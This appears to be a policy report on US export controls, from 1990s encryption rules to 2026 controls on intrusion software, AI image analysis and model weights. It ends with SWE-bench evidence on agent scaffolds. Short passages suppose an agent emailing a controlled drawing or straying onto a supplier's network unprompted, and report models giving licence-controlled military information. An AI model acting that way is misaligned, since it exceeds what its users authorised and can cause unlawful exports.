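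The court rulings alone therefore don't seem to explain the change of policy. The government kept its licensing system after losing in 1996 and again after losing in 1997, then relaxed it in 2000, when no order against it was in effect. But officials could not know how the larger Ninth Circuit panel would rule, and a loss there would have been much harder to undo. We can't learn from the judges' opinions how much this worried officials, because judges explain only their own decisions.

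The lawsuits probably had the most influence on the part of the 2000 rule that freed publicly available source code. Karn, Bernstein and Junger were all asking for that, while the big software companies cared more about selling finished products. This is still a guess based on what each group wanted. Confirming it would require internal memos in which officials compared the risk of losing in court with the other pressures on them.

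## Why the controls were lifted and what remained

The US government lifted most of its encryption controls between 1998 and 2000, after trying twice to get companies to build access for investigators into their products. Businesses, Congress, foreign competitors and the courts were all pressing for change by then, so it is hard to rank the causes. Officials kept more of the controls than people usually remember, and encryption products still have their own export rules in 2026.

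### Clipper and key recovery

In April 1993 the White House announced a telephone encryption chip soon known as Clipper. Its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the chip as a voluntary program that would improve privacy and still meet "the legitimate needs of law enforcement". Clipper was stronger than many products on the market, but escrow agents would hold the keys, and investigators with legal authority could get them. A report from the time, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, said AT&T would put the chip in its products. American companies that wanted to use the devices could apply for export licenses case by case.

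Few customers outside the government bought Clipper. Nobody had to use it, and foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose encryption keys American officials could obtain.

The next plan, key recovery, also covered software and let private companies hold the keys. CIA director John Deutch explained the reasoning in two September 1996 memos that the agency released in 2000, one of which was *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (1996). Deutch wrote that export rules were the government's "principal lever" because there were no controls on encryption inside the United States. Companies wanted products they could sell everywhere, so a condition on exports would also affect what Americans bought.

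Deutch proposed letting companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery. The proposal would also move licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department as a further "carrot". The Justice Department objected that companies would have too little reason to keep their promises. It wanted a law that, after two years, would ban importing encryption without key recovery, and perhaps also making and selling it in the United States. The White House science office objected that the government would find it hard to withdraw permission for 56-bit exports later. Vice President Gore asked for tougher terms, and Deutch responded by proposing six-month licenses that depended on progress reports.

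Gore announced the offer on 1 October (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1996). After two years, companies would no longer be able to export 56-bit products without key recovery.

Both objections turned out to be right. Dozens of companies filed plans, but in 1997 the Bureau of Export Administration reported that it had approved only three key recovery products under the new license exception. In September 1998, three months before the deadline, the administration permanently allowed 56-bit exports and stopped asking for the plans. By then 56-bit encryption was already out of date, because EFF's machine had broken a 56-bit key that July.

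### The step-by-step relaxation of 1998

The 1998 changes allowed some customers to receive encryption much stronger than 56 bits. In the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998), William Reinsch of the Commerce Department said that companies could send encryption of any strength to their own foreign subsidiaries, except in seven countries that the United States listed as supporting terrorism. Banks in 45 countries could already buy encryption of any strength, and now insurers, health organizations and online merchants in those countries could too.

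The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), the rule that put this into effect on 31 December, made fine distinctions between customers and between uses. A foreign online shop could use strong American encryption to take orders and payments, but not for general messaging or for communication between its customers. Drug manufacturers did not count as health organizations. Exporters of the newly eligible products still had to submit them for a one-time technical review.

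Many exports still went through individual licensing. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) records 1,749 encryption license applications in fiscal 1999, and officials refused 20 of them. They also approved 309 cases for exporting products of 56 bits or more under the new license exception.

### The Wassenaar agreement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member applies a common list of controlled items through its own laws. In December 1998, its 33 members stopped controlling encryption with keys of up to 56 bits. They also added mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits to the list.

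The participants gave very different accounts of what they had agreed. In USIS's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), the US Commerce Department said the members had closed "a significant loophole". The German economics ministry announced that controls had been relaxed and that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for key recovery products. In *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), Kuner, who translated the statement, took "certain states" to mean the United States. In its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), the Internet Architecture Board, which helps oversee internet standards, deplored the changes as a further limit on encryption software.

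Each account is right about part of the agreement. The United States persuaded other governments to accept authority over strong mass-market products, but not to adopt its preferred condition for releasing them. According to the German ministry, the 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless the members renewed it, and the rules for freely available software did not change. Foreign programmers could still give strong encryption away, so the agreement did not restrict projects like SSLeay.

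### From the 1999 announcement to the 2000 rules

On 16 September 1999 the administration abandoned its lists of approved industries and countries. In *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999), the White House promised that companies could export products of any key length to private buyers after a technical review. They could also export retail products to governments. Seven countries remained off limits.

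The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) turned this into law on 14 January 2000. An exporter could ship to private buyers 30 days after submitting a complete request for review, unless officials objected. American companies could also share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review.

The January rule also eased the controls on published source code, which the September announcement had not mentioned. An author who charged no royalty on products made with the code could post it online without a review, as long as they emailed the bureau the web address or sent it a copy by the time of posting. Public source code that carried such a royalty could also be exported by notifying the bureau. Authors no longer had to screen downloads, and posting the code where anybody could get it did not count as knowingly exporting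 it to a banned country. Sending it directly to someone in one of those countries was still illegal.

A second rule, also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items*, followed in October 2000. It dropped the waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and stopped treating their governments differently from private buyers. It also extended the source code provision to object code compiled from that source (Federal Register, 2000).

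| Step | What became easier to export | What still applied |
|---|---|---|
| US rule, December 1998 | 56-bit products to nearly all countries; any key length to US subsidiaries and selected industries | Technical review; licenses for most other strong products |
| Wassenaar, December 1998 | Products up to 56 bits; mass-market hardware up to 64 | New controls on mass-market software above 64 bits |
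| US rule, January 2000 | Any key length to private buyers; retail products to governments too; published source code | Review of most products; some sales reports; licenses for other government sales; banned countries |
| US rule, October 2000 | Faster exports to the EU and eight other countries; object code compiled from published source | Banned countries and many product reviews |

### Why officials gave way

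The growth of online business fits the order of events well. Officials relaxed the controls for banks first, then for insurers and online shops, and only later for everybody else. By the White House's account, Gore asked in March 1998 for more intensive talks with industry, and the relaxations came six months later. Officials thanked two industry coalitions by name in both 1998 and 1999. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), the cabinet report behind the 1999 policy, listed the "clear need for strong encryption for electronic commerce" among the reasons the old balance was failing. Companies had been complaining since the early 1990s, so lobbying alone does not explain the timing of their success. They had a stronger case once much more of the economy depended on secure connections.

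Congress also gave the administration a reason to act soon. Deutch had warned in 1996 that doing nothing risked "unacceptable decontrol legislation". By 1999 the SAFE Act, a bill to remove most of the controls, had majority support in the House. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre attacked it in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) and said the Defense Department would ask for a veto. Hamre objected most to losing the technical reviews and the reports on where products had gone, and the administration's own plan kept both. The plan looks like an attempt to give companies enough of what they wanted that Congress would not insist on the rest. Overriding a veto would have taken two-thirds of both houses, so the bill's supporters could press the administration but could not be certain of winning.

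Officials also cited foreign supply as a reason for lifting the controls, but it explains the timing less well. Deutch warned in a 1996 memo that tight controls would encourage foreign encryption, and surveys had been finding hundreds of foreign products for years. Yet Clinton's order that year let officials disregard these products. In its 2000 report, the Bureau of Export Administration argued both that few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and that the new policy responded to developments in foreign markets. The link to foreign supply is clearer for the October 2000 rule. In January, the bureau had promised to act if the EU let its companies export encryption freely within Europe and to other listed countries. Nine months later, the bureau gave American companies easier access to most of the same markets.

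The lawsuits more plausibly explain one provision than the whole retreat. CIOL, a technology news site, reported in 1999 that observers thought the administration was acting just before events made the old rules impossible to keep, and cited the appeals court ruling for Bernstein that May. The court did not withdraw that ruling until two weeks after the administration announced its plan on 16 September, so officials could have been responding to a defeat. But nothing in the September documents would have let Bernstein post his program without a review.

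The provision on published source code appeared only in January, while a larger panel was preparing to rehear the case. The bureau said the provision was partly meant to take account of open-source development, and it had spent the autumn consulting companies. But the timing is also consistent with wanting to avoid a loss at the rehearing. Deutch's 1996 memos show a similar wariness of the courts. In them, he recommended returning control of encryption exports to the State Department if Congress passed a new export law without limits on judicial review, but he did not cite the lawsuits as a reason to relax the rules.

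The intelligence agencies said they had changed their minds. Hamre said the Defense Department had written the first draft of the 1999 strategy, and denied that it was a relaxation. The old rules, which treated each country, industry and key length differently, had become so complex that people made mistakes. The department also needed to protect its own communications, 95 percent of which went over commercial systems or public networks. The agencies would have to develop "new tools and techniques" to read encrypted traffic, and sales reports would help them decide which products to study.

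This account is hard to check. Hamre was defending a policy at a press conference, minutes after reading a news report that the White House had abandoned national security. He said he could not discuss parts of the budget, and Attorney General Janet Reno would not tell reporters how investigators would read a terrorist's message encrypted with a key longer than 64 bits. Reno admitted that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption. The administration asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI technical center, which is some evidence that it expected to rely on other methods. But the officials were describing tools they still had to build, so new capabilities cannot explain why they gave up the old controls in 1999.

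Online commerce and the threat from Congress together probably explain the timing. The agencies' willingness to accept the change explains why reviews and reports survived, and the pending rehearing is the best available explanation for the special treatment of source code. Diffie and Landau, who worked in the computer industry, called the January rule the product of a "protracted tug of war" between that industry and the government. The rule was also fairly stable. After the attacks of 2001, when a reversal would have been easiest to justify, Diffie and Landau published an article titled *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

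### The duties that still apply to products

A company that exports an encryption product today usually does not need an individual license, but it must determine the product's category. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets companies classify many ordinary products themselves. For more sensitive products, the company must submit a classification request and wait 30 days, and for some of these it must also report sales twice a year. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) created much of this division by easing the review of less sensitive products.

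Government buyers still get closer attention. Under the current text of section 742.15, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve a company's sales to "more sensitive government end users" under a four-year arrangement. BIS may require advance notice of each shipment, and the arrangement cannot cover countries under embargo or on the terrorism list. Fourteen years after the main relaxation, BIS was still enforcing the rules and fined Wind River for unlicensed encryption exports.

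For product exporters, reporting therefore only partly replaced the need for permission. With ordinary products, they now mostly tell the government what they have made. With sensitive products, a 30-day review can still delay the first sale, and selling to some customers still requires a license.

### The published exclusion

People who publish code have much more freedom. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, often called the published exclusion, takes most public software and technology out of the rules altogether. As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified software or technology as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include:

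- subscriptions that anyone can buy
- material in public libraries
- material distributed at open conferences
- files on a public website
- manuscripts, data or algorithms sent to journals, co-authors or conference organizers with the intention of making them public

The exclusion depends on whether people are free to get the material and pass it on. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about a 2026 order restricting AI models, describes the exclusion as covering software that has been "widely disseminated". This is a little misleading, because a file on a public website can qualify even if nobody has downloaded it. A license that forbids sharing may disqualify a program even if it has millions of users.

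Encryption is the older of two exceptions to the general exclusion. Officials made the exception in 1996 and have narrowed it in stages since then. The 2000 rule put published source code under a license exception, so it stayed inside the regulations, but exporters could send it abroad if they gave notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) then removed certain published object code from the regulations. Since September 2016, published source code has also been outside the regulations once its author has sent any required notice.

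In 2021 BIS limited the notice requirement to "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has approved. Someone who posts a program using a standard method no longer has to notify the government, but a researcher with a new method, like Bernstein in 1992, may still have to do so by email.

This freedom does not cover everything built with published code. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* that a product is not publicly available just because it contains or calls open-source encryption. If the combination has encryption functions, the company has to classify the whole product. As under the old rule, posting encryption software online can still count as an export, unless it is published source code that meets the conditions above.

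The second exception, which dates from 2020, concerns guns. A file for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stays under the regulations if somebody posts it online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. By then officials had largely stopped requiring programmers to get permission to publish encryption code, but they brought these gun files back under control because a machine could use them directly. They did this by adding one paragraph to section 734.7, and they could add another for a different kind of software.

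## Later US software controls and how they apply to agents

Since 2013 the US government has tried to control three more kinds of digital item: platforms for breaking into computers, AI software for analysing satellite and aerial images, and the weights of the most capable closed AI models. Officials had learned at least one lesson from encryption, because none of the three controls ever covered published material, but they still struggled to describe what they wanted to control. Only the control on break-in platforms is certainly still in force, and it is the most likely of the three to cover an agent.

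### Intrusion software

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added items related to "intrusion software" to their common control list. The term means, roughly, software that is designed to escape detection or defeat a device's protections, and that copies or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. Spyware on a journalist's phone is an example. The new controls covered the platforms used to generate, deliver and control such software, and the technical know-how for building either the platforms or the software. They did not cover the software itself. If they had, a traveller with an infected laptop might have needed an export licence.

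This is the closest precedent for regulating an orchestration framework, which also directs other software and collects the results. In both cases, officials have to decide when such a tool is dangerous enough to control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a US version of the rule on 20 May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. BIS later explained in *Information Security Controls* (2021) that many commenters thought the wording covered far more than officials intended and would burden legitimate business. They also feared that the control on know-how could cripple security research.

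These fears were reasonable, because the entry described what the tools did, and attackers and defenders often need tools that do the same things. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks before criminals do, and a realistic test may need a platform that builds and delivers working attacks. A researcher in Ohio who finds a flaw in a German product usually has to tell the manufacturer how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation can be know-how for developing intrusion software. Even an automatic updater delivers outside code that changes how a program runs.

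American negotiators went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 rather than try to fix the problem in the government's own draft. The members published new wording in December 2017.

| Problem with the 2013 wording | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|
| It covered tools for operating or communicating with intrusion software, which defenders also need | The entry now covers "command and control", along with generation and delivery |
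| Researchers could need a licence to explain a flaw or an attack | Know-how exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response is exempt |
| It could cover ordinary update tools | Tools limited to updates are exempt if the system's owner or administrator authorises the update and the result is not intrusion software or a platform for it |

The exemption covers know-how exchanged with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack, but not the sale of the same information to a buyer who wants to use it. The changes also left penetration-testing platforms on the list if their makers designed them to generate or deliver attacks.

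BIS adopted the new wording in October 2021. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, explained that exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada unless an exception applied. BIS created a new exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

| Customer | Does ACE cover the sale? |
|---|---|
| A private company in most countries | Yes |
| A government body in a country of concern (Country Group D) | No, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
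| A private company in China, Russia or another country in groups D:1 or D:5 | No, unless it is a US subsidiary, financial firm, insurer or medical institution, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Anyone in a country in groups E:1 or E:2, such as Iran or Cuba | No |
| Anyone the exporter has reason to know will use the product on systems without permission | No |

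The exception therefore spares most sales from licensing, but the vendor has to know a lot about each customer. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called ACE "highly fact-specific" and said this limited its usefulness. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* warned that the rule would add considerable complexity for the security community. The table suggests that both firms were right, although law firms have a financial interest in stressing how complicated rules are.

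BIS expected the paperwork to cost $2,520 a year, based on 170 extra licence applications taking 29.6 minutes each. The estimate covers filling in the form, but not classifying the product or investigating the customer. BIS had no export data for the new entries, so it estimated 50 of the 170 applications from general figures for telecommunications, computer and information services.

The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, more than eight years after Wassenaar adopted the first version. The government asked researchers first and renegotiated an international agreement because of their answers, whereas in 1996 the Commerce Department put its encryption rules into force immediately and left researchers to challenge them in court. The later process was much better, but a rule for agent frameworks that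 took eight years would probably describe software that developers had already replaced.

The rule's effect is harder to determine. In *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a response to spying and other malicious activity. The bureau's estimates count shipments and applications, so they can't show whether spyware became harder to buy.

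If officials tried to control "software for the command and control of AI agents", they could easily repeat the 2013 mistake. Those words would also cover a dashboard that lets a company monitor and stop its own agents. Officials could exempt products that only monitor or restrict agents, but most frameworks combine these functions with the ones that run the agents.

### Software for analysing satellite images

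BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence from 6 January 2020 to export certain image-analysis software anywhere except Canada. The software trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used to recognise images, to find objects such as vehicles and houses. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software*, the only licence exception was for exports by or to US government agencies. BIS considered licence applications case by case.

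The control applied only to software designed for this kind of training that did all of the following:

1. It let users pick out objects through a graphical interface, to collect examples of what they were and were not looking for.
2. It made the examples of the target more uniform in scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the network on the examples.
4. It used the trained network to find more objects by matching their rotational patterns.

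Dave Aitel, the founder of the security company Immunity, thought that only the fourth item differed from ordinary machine learning. In *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, he also objected that the rule contained no numbers. A chip rule can specify a size in nanometres, which leaves little room for argument, but under this rule the same code could be free of controls if somebody sold it for medical images. He concluded that the more generally useful a technology is, the less a control on one use can achieve.

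The rule covered only products that did all four things, which exempted most developers but also made the rule easy to avoid. A vendor could leave out the graphical interface. That would once have made the product awkward to use, but an agent can run the same training code through typed commands. A scaffold could also connect to a model already trained to recognise vehicles, so the product would not need to train one. Regulators who list the features of a typical agent product would probably have the same trouble, because developers can move a feature into the model or a separate tool.

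BIS had put the software in a temporary category, 0Y521, which it uses for technologies that do not yet have a permanent entry. *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* (Braverman and Wong, 2020) explained that the classification would expire automatically unless BIS extended it, and that it could last up to three years in total. When it expired, the software would become EAR99, the label for items that are subject to the regulations but not on the control list. Most exports of EAR99 items need no licence.

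Within the first year, the United States asked Wassenaar to adopt the control. While it waited, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the temporary classification twice, the second time through 5 January 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security 2021, 2022). Any further extension required a senior official to publish a finding that it was in the national interest. The control has therefore probably lapsed, but exporters should check its entry in the table of temporary classifications, which was still part of the regulations in June 2026 (CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*).

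The expiry date was an improvement on the encryption rules because officials had to justify keeping the control, rather than opponents having to persuade the government to remove it. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use the same temporary category for AI models once it had identified the technical characteristics that concerned it. BIS could also use the category for agent software, but it would first need a better description than the one for satellite images.

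### The weights of closed AI models

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also introduced a control on model weights under entry 4E091.

The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporters needed a licence for every country and had to expect a refusal, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). But an exception covered companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries, unless they sent the weights to a country under a US arms embargo. Models with published weights were exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export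 Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. So were closed models less powerful than the best published ones, even if their training exceeded the threshold.

Officials could set a numerical limit on training operations, as they had on key length for encryption. The second exemption also addressed an old complaint that the encryption rules let officials ignore foreign products. Under the 2025 rule, any improvement in the best published model would have automatically exempted more closed models.

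The number of training operations is still a poor measure of an agent's capability, because a better scaffold or more time to run may make the agent far more capable without changing that number.

Companies never had to comply with the weights control, but writers disagree about when it ended. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, noticed that Commerce wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but wrote in the PDF version that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule.

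BIS sent a final rule rescinding parts of the framework for White House review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded on 12 May that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress before it took effect.

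BIS rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026 with the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and stated that the framework had "never been enforced". The rule removed entry 4E091, which covered model weights, but kept some of the provisions on chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025, 18 months too early. Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, when Commerce restricted access to two Anthropic models, but Commerce cited other powers.

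### Four agent products under the current rules

To decide whether an agent product needs a licence, an exporter first checks whether the EAR cover it and whether the exclusion for published software applies. If the product is still subject to the rules, the exporter checks the control list and then considers who will use the product and for what. The answers below assume that an American company makes each product.

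| Product | Subject to the rules? | Published? | On the control list? | Could the end use or user matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source orchestration framework | No | Yes | No need to ask | Not for the published code |
| Hosted commercial agent | The software is, but using it remotely has traditionally not been an export | No | Usually only because of encryption, if at all | Yes, for downloads and controlled information; disputed for access |
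| Custom multi-agent system for a foreign client | Yes | Only any public code it reuses | Depends on what it does | Yes |
| Closed agent for offensive security testing | Yes | No | Yes, if designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software | Yes |

#### The open-source framework

The clearest case is an agent framework that anyone can download and pass on. Its code is generally outside the export rules, so a Chinese company or a foreign army can download it without a licence. Including encryption code would not usually change this, though the author may have to notify the government if the encryption method is unusual.

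The rules may still apply to the company's other activities. For example, they may cover a closed extension for paying customers because it is not published. The law also lets the government regulate some high-risk activities by Americans in addition to exports, so a maintainer who helped a foreign intelligence agency adapt the framework could face legal trouble even though the download was legal.

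BIS stated in its 2021 intrusion rule that published software was not subject to the regulations, and even a framework for attacking computers can qualify for this exclusion. A company that needed a licence for a closed attack platform could therefore avoid the requirement by publishing the whole program. Most companies would not want to give away their product, but a volunteer might not mind. The exclusion protects open research, but it also allows a dangerous program that is published to face fewer restrictions than a harmless one that is not.

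#### The hosted agent

Suppose a customer in Brazil uses an agent through a web browser, while the scaffold and model stay on servers in the United States. The software is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States and unpublished. But according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS traditionally did not treat this arrangement as an export, as long as the customer could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

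If the company also supplies a desktop program, that program is an ordinary export. The company might therefore need to classify a small program that runs commands on the customer's computer, but not the much larger system on its own servers.

The legal position on remote access became less certain in 2026. In its June directive, Commerce treated access to Anthropic's models as needing a licence. Mayer Brown pointed out that this conflicted with BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It also noted that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which BIS would hardly need if it already had that power. This is a good argument, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt.

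The November rule then created a narrower restriction, requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule could affect a provider that runs agents for a large Chinese company from a data center in Malaysia. But the licence is for the chips, and the rule does not list agent software or make every foreign login an export.

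Export controls may also apply to an agent's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that information for making a controlled item is subject to the rules even if an AI model generates it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of military equipment. Each model gave information about at least one kind of equipment that an export-control expert thought would probably require a licence under the ITAR. The researchers asked ordinary questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. They could not confirm that the information was accurate, because they did not build anything from it.

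An article in Just Security argues that the company offering the model is probably the exporter, because it controls who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Under the rules on civil penalties, the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The exclusion for published information may not help, since a model can combine public facts into something new and gives its answer to one person rather than to the public.

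The customer using an agent may sometimes be the exporter. Suppose an American engineer asks an agent to gather documents for a supplier in India, and the agent emails the supplier a controlled drawing from the company's files. The drawing has left the country just as if the engineer had sent it. The engineer's company had authority over the drawing and decided to let the agent send email, so the company looks more like the exporter than the agent's provider does. The case against the provider would be stronger if the agent was only supposed to summarise the drawing and sent it by mistake.

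#### The custom system for a foreign client

An American consultancy builds a system for a Malaysian delivery company. One agent plans routes, another checks customs forms and a third answers customers. The client pays for a private copy, so the finished system is subject to the EAR even if the consultancy used a free framework. It is probably EAR99, unless its own encryption functions bring it under the encryption entries. A normal sale to this client should not need a licence.

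The answer could be very different if the client makes military drones and wants agents that improve flight-control software. The control list includes software specially designed to develop or produce certain controlled equipment. The consultancy would have to compare the system's purpose with the entries for such software, and possibly with the ITAR. The agents' tools and instructions might affect whether the system is controlled, but the number of agents would not.

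The instructions are harder to classify. The EAR define a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that can be converted into a form it can execute. A skill file might fit this definition, but the drafters were not thinking of language models. Even if it does not, the file could be controlled if it contains the know-how needed to build a listed item. For example, instructions for adjusting a controlled radar would be risky to export whether BIS called them software or technology.

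The deemed-export rule can also affect the consultancy's foreign staff in the United States. The rule covers source code but not object code, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. This rarely matters if the delivery system is EAR99. If the software is on the control list, the consultancy might need a licence before a foreign engineer can work on the source code, even if the engineer can run the finished program freely.

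Finally, the consultancy has to check who will use the system and why. The customer or the purpose can trigger a licence requirement even if the software is not on the list. In its *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave nuclear projects and weapons of mass destruction as examples of restricted uses. The Bureau can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that particular exports need a licence.

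The client's owners may also matter. BIS had extended some restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted parties, but suspended the change after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* gave 9 November 2026 as the end of the suspension, so a consultancy now has to check whether the wider rule is back in force.

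#### The offensive security agent

The last product is a closed agent that finds a weakness in a customer's network, writes code to exploit it, installs a hidden program and controls that program from a dashboard. The agent is unpublished and subject to the rules. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, so the agent fits that entry if the hidden program meets the definition of intrusion software.

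Other security agents are harder to classify. One that only looks for outdated software and writes a report probably falls outside the entry. A general coding agent probably does too, even if a skilled user can make it write an attack, because its developers did not design it for that. But the entry also covers software "modified" for intrusion. A vendor could take a general agent and add prompts, attack tools and a way to deliver the results. Adding the tools makes it easier to argue that the vendor has modified the software. If the vendor changed only the prompts, it would be unclear whether that counted as modification.

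A product also stays under the encryption entries, rather than the intrusion entry, if it contains certain controlled encryption functions that customers can use. Attack platforms often encrypt their messages to avoid detection, so the vendor may have to start with the encryption rules that developed from those of the 1990s. An especially sensitive product designed for intelligence work might fall under the ITAR instead.

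If the product is under 4D004, the vendor could use ACE to sell it to a private German company for authorised testing. The vendor would need a licence to sell it to a private software company in China. ACE might cover a sale to a privately owned Chinese bank, but it would not cover a sale to a Chinese ministry. The vendor could also use ACE to let most foreign employees in the United States work on the source code, but not an Iranian citizen without US residence rights.

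ACE does not apply if the vendor has reason to know that the customer will use the product on systems without permission. For an ordinary tool, the vendor mostly has to check the customer and the contract. But an agent might move from the customer's network to a supplier's without anyone telling it to. One unexpected error would not necessarily give the vendor reason to know about future attacks, but a vendor that had seen the same error in several earlier tests would find it hard to claim ignorance. The 2021 rule did not address this problem because it assumed that people decide how to use the tool.

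If the vendor hosted the product, a foreign customer who used the agent through a browser would not receive the listed platform, under BIS's older view. The customer might still receive attack code and an explanation of how to develop more. Being intrusion software does not by itself put the finished attack code on the list, but the explanation could be controlled know-how unless the exemption for disclosure or incident response applied. The vendor could therefore need a licence for the agent's explanation even if it kept all its own software in the United States.

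## Evidence on whether agent software can be contained

An export control on agent software could keep useful capabilities from people abroad only if scaffolds add a lot to the models they run, outsiders can't easily write their own, and copies don't spread. For ordinary programming work in late 2026, none of these conditions seems to hold. Strong models do nearly as well in a scaffold of about a hundred lines as in a large one, and models can improve their own scaffolds. When Anthropic accidentally published the code of its coding agent in March 2026, it could not get all the copies back. Scaffolds still make a large difference to weaker models and in some specialised fields.

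### How much a scaffold adds

Researchers measure what a scaffold contributes by giving one model the same tasks in several scaffolds. Many use SWE-bench or one of its successors, which are collections of real problem reports from software projects. The agent changes the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change works.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice of model does. They ran three models on 100 SWE-bench tasks in three scaffolds of their own. The simplest could not shorten the context or retry a failed action. The second could do both, and the most elaborate also checked each step, detected when the model was repeating itself and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest scaffold to the most elaborate raised GLM-5.1's score from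 52.5 to 65.5 per cent, and raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Switching models within one scaffold changed the score by at most 5 points.

The models made so little difference partly because Zhang and colleagues had chosen three that were close together on a public leaderboard. Pairs of models often swapped ranks when the scaffold changed, but some of the margins were tiny. In the simplest scaffold, GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 by half a point, which is one run out of 200. The evidence that better scaffolds help is stronger, since all three models improved with each upgrade.

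Five months later, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and Reflection AI got a very different result with newer models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 642 tasks in three scaffolds that developers already use. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 scored 95.6 to 96.6 per cent across the three scaffolds, and Kimi K3 scored 96.0 to 97.7 per cent. Only Inkling, the weakest model, varied much, from 84.1 to 91.6 per cent. Differences between tasks accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, differences between models for 2.7 per cent, and differences between scaffolds for 0.3 per cent.

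A score of 96 per cent leaves little room for a better scaffold to raise it, so real differences between scaffolds could be missed on this benchmark. But the pattern is much the same on the 51 hardest tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold and Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, while Inkling solved 21 to 32, depending on the scaffold.

The two experiments also placed very different limits on their agents. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after 50 steps. Dan and colleagues set no step limit, allowed a million tokens of context (a token is a short piece of text) and stopped the agent only after 50 minutes. An agent with such loose limits can waste a few steps and still finish, so it gains less from a scaffold that manages its context carefully.

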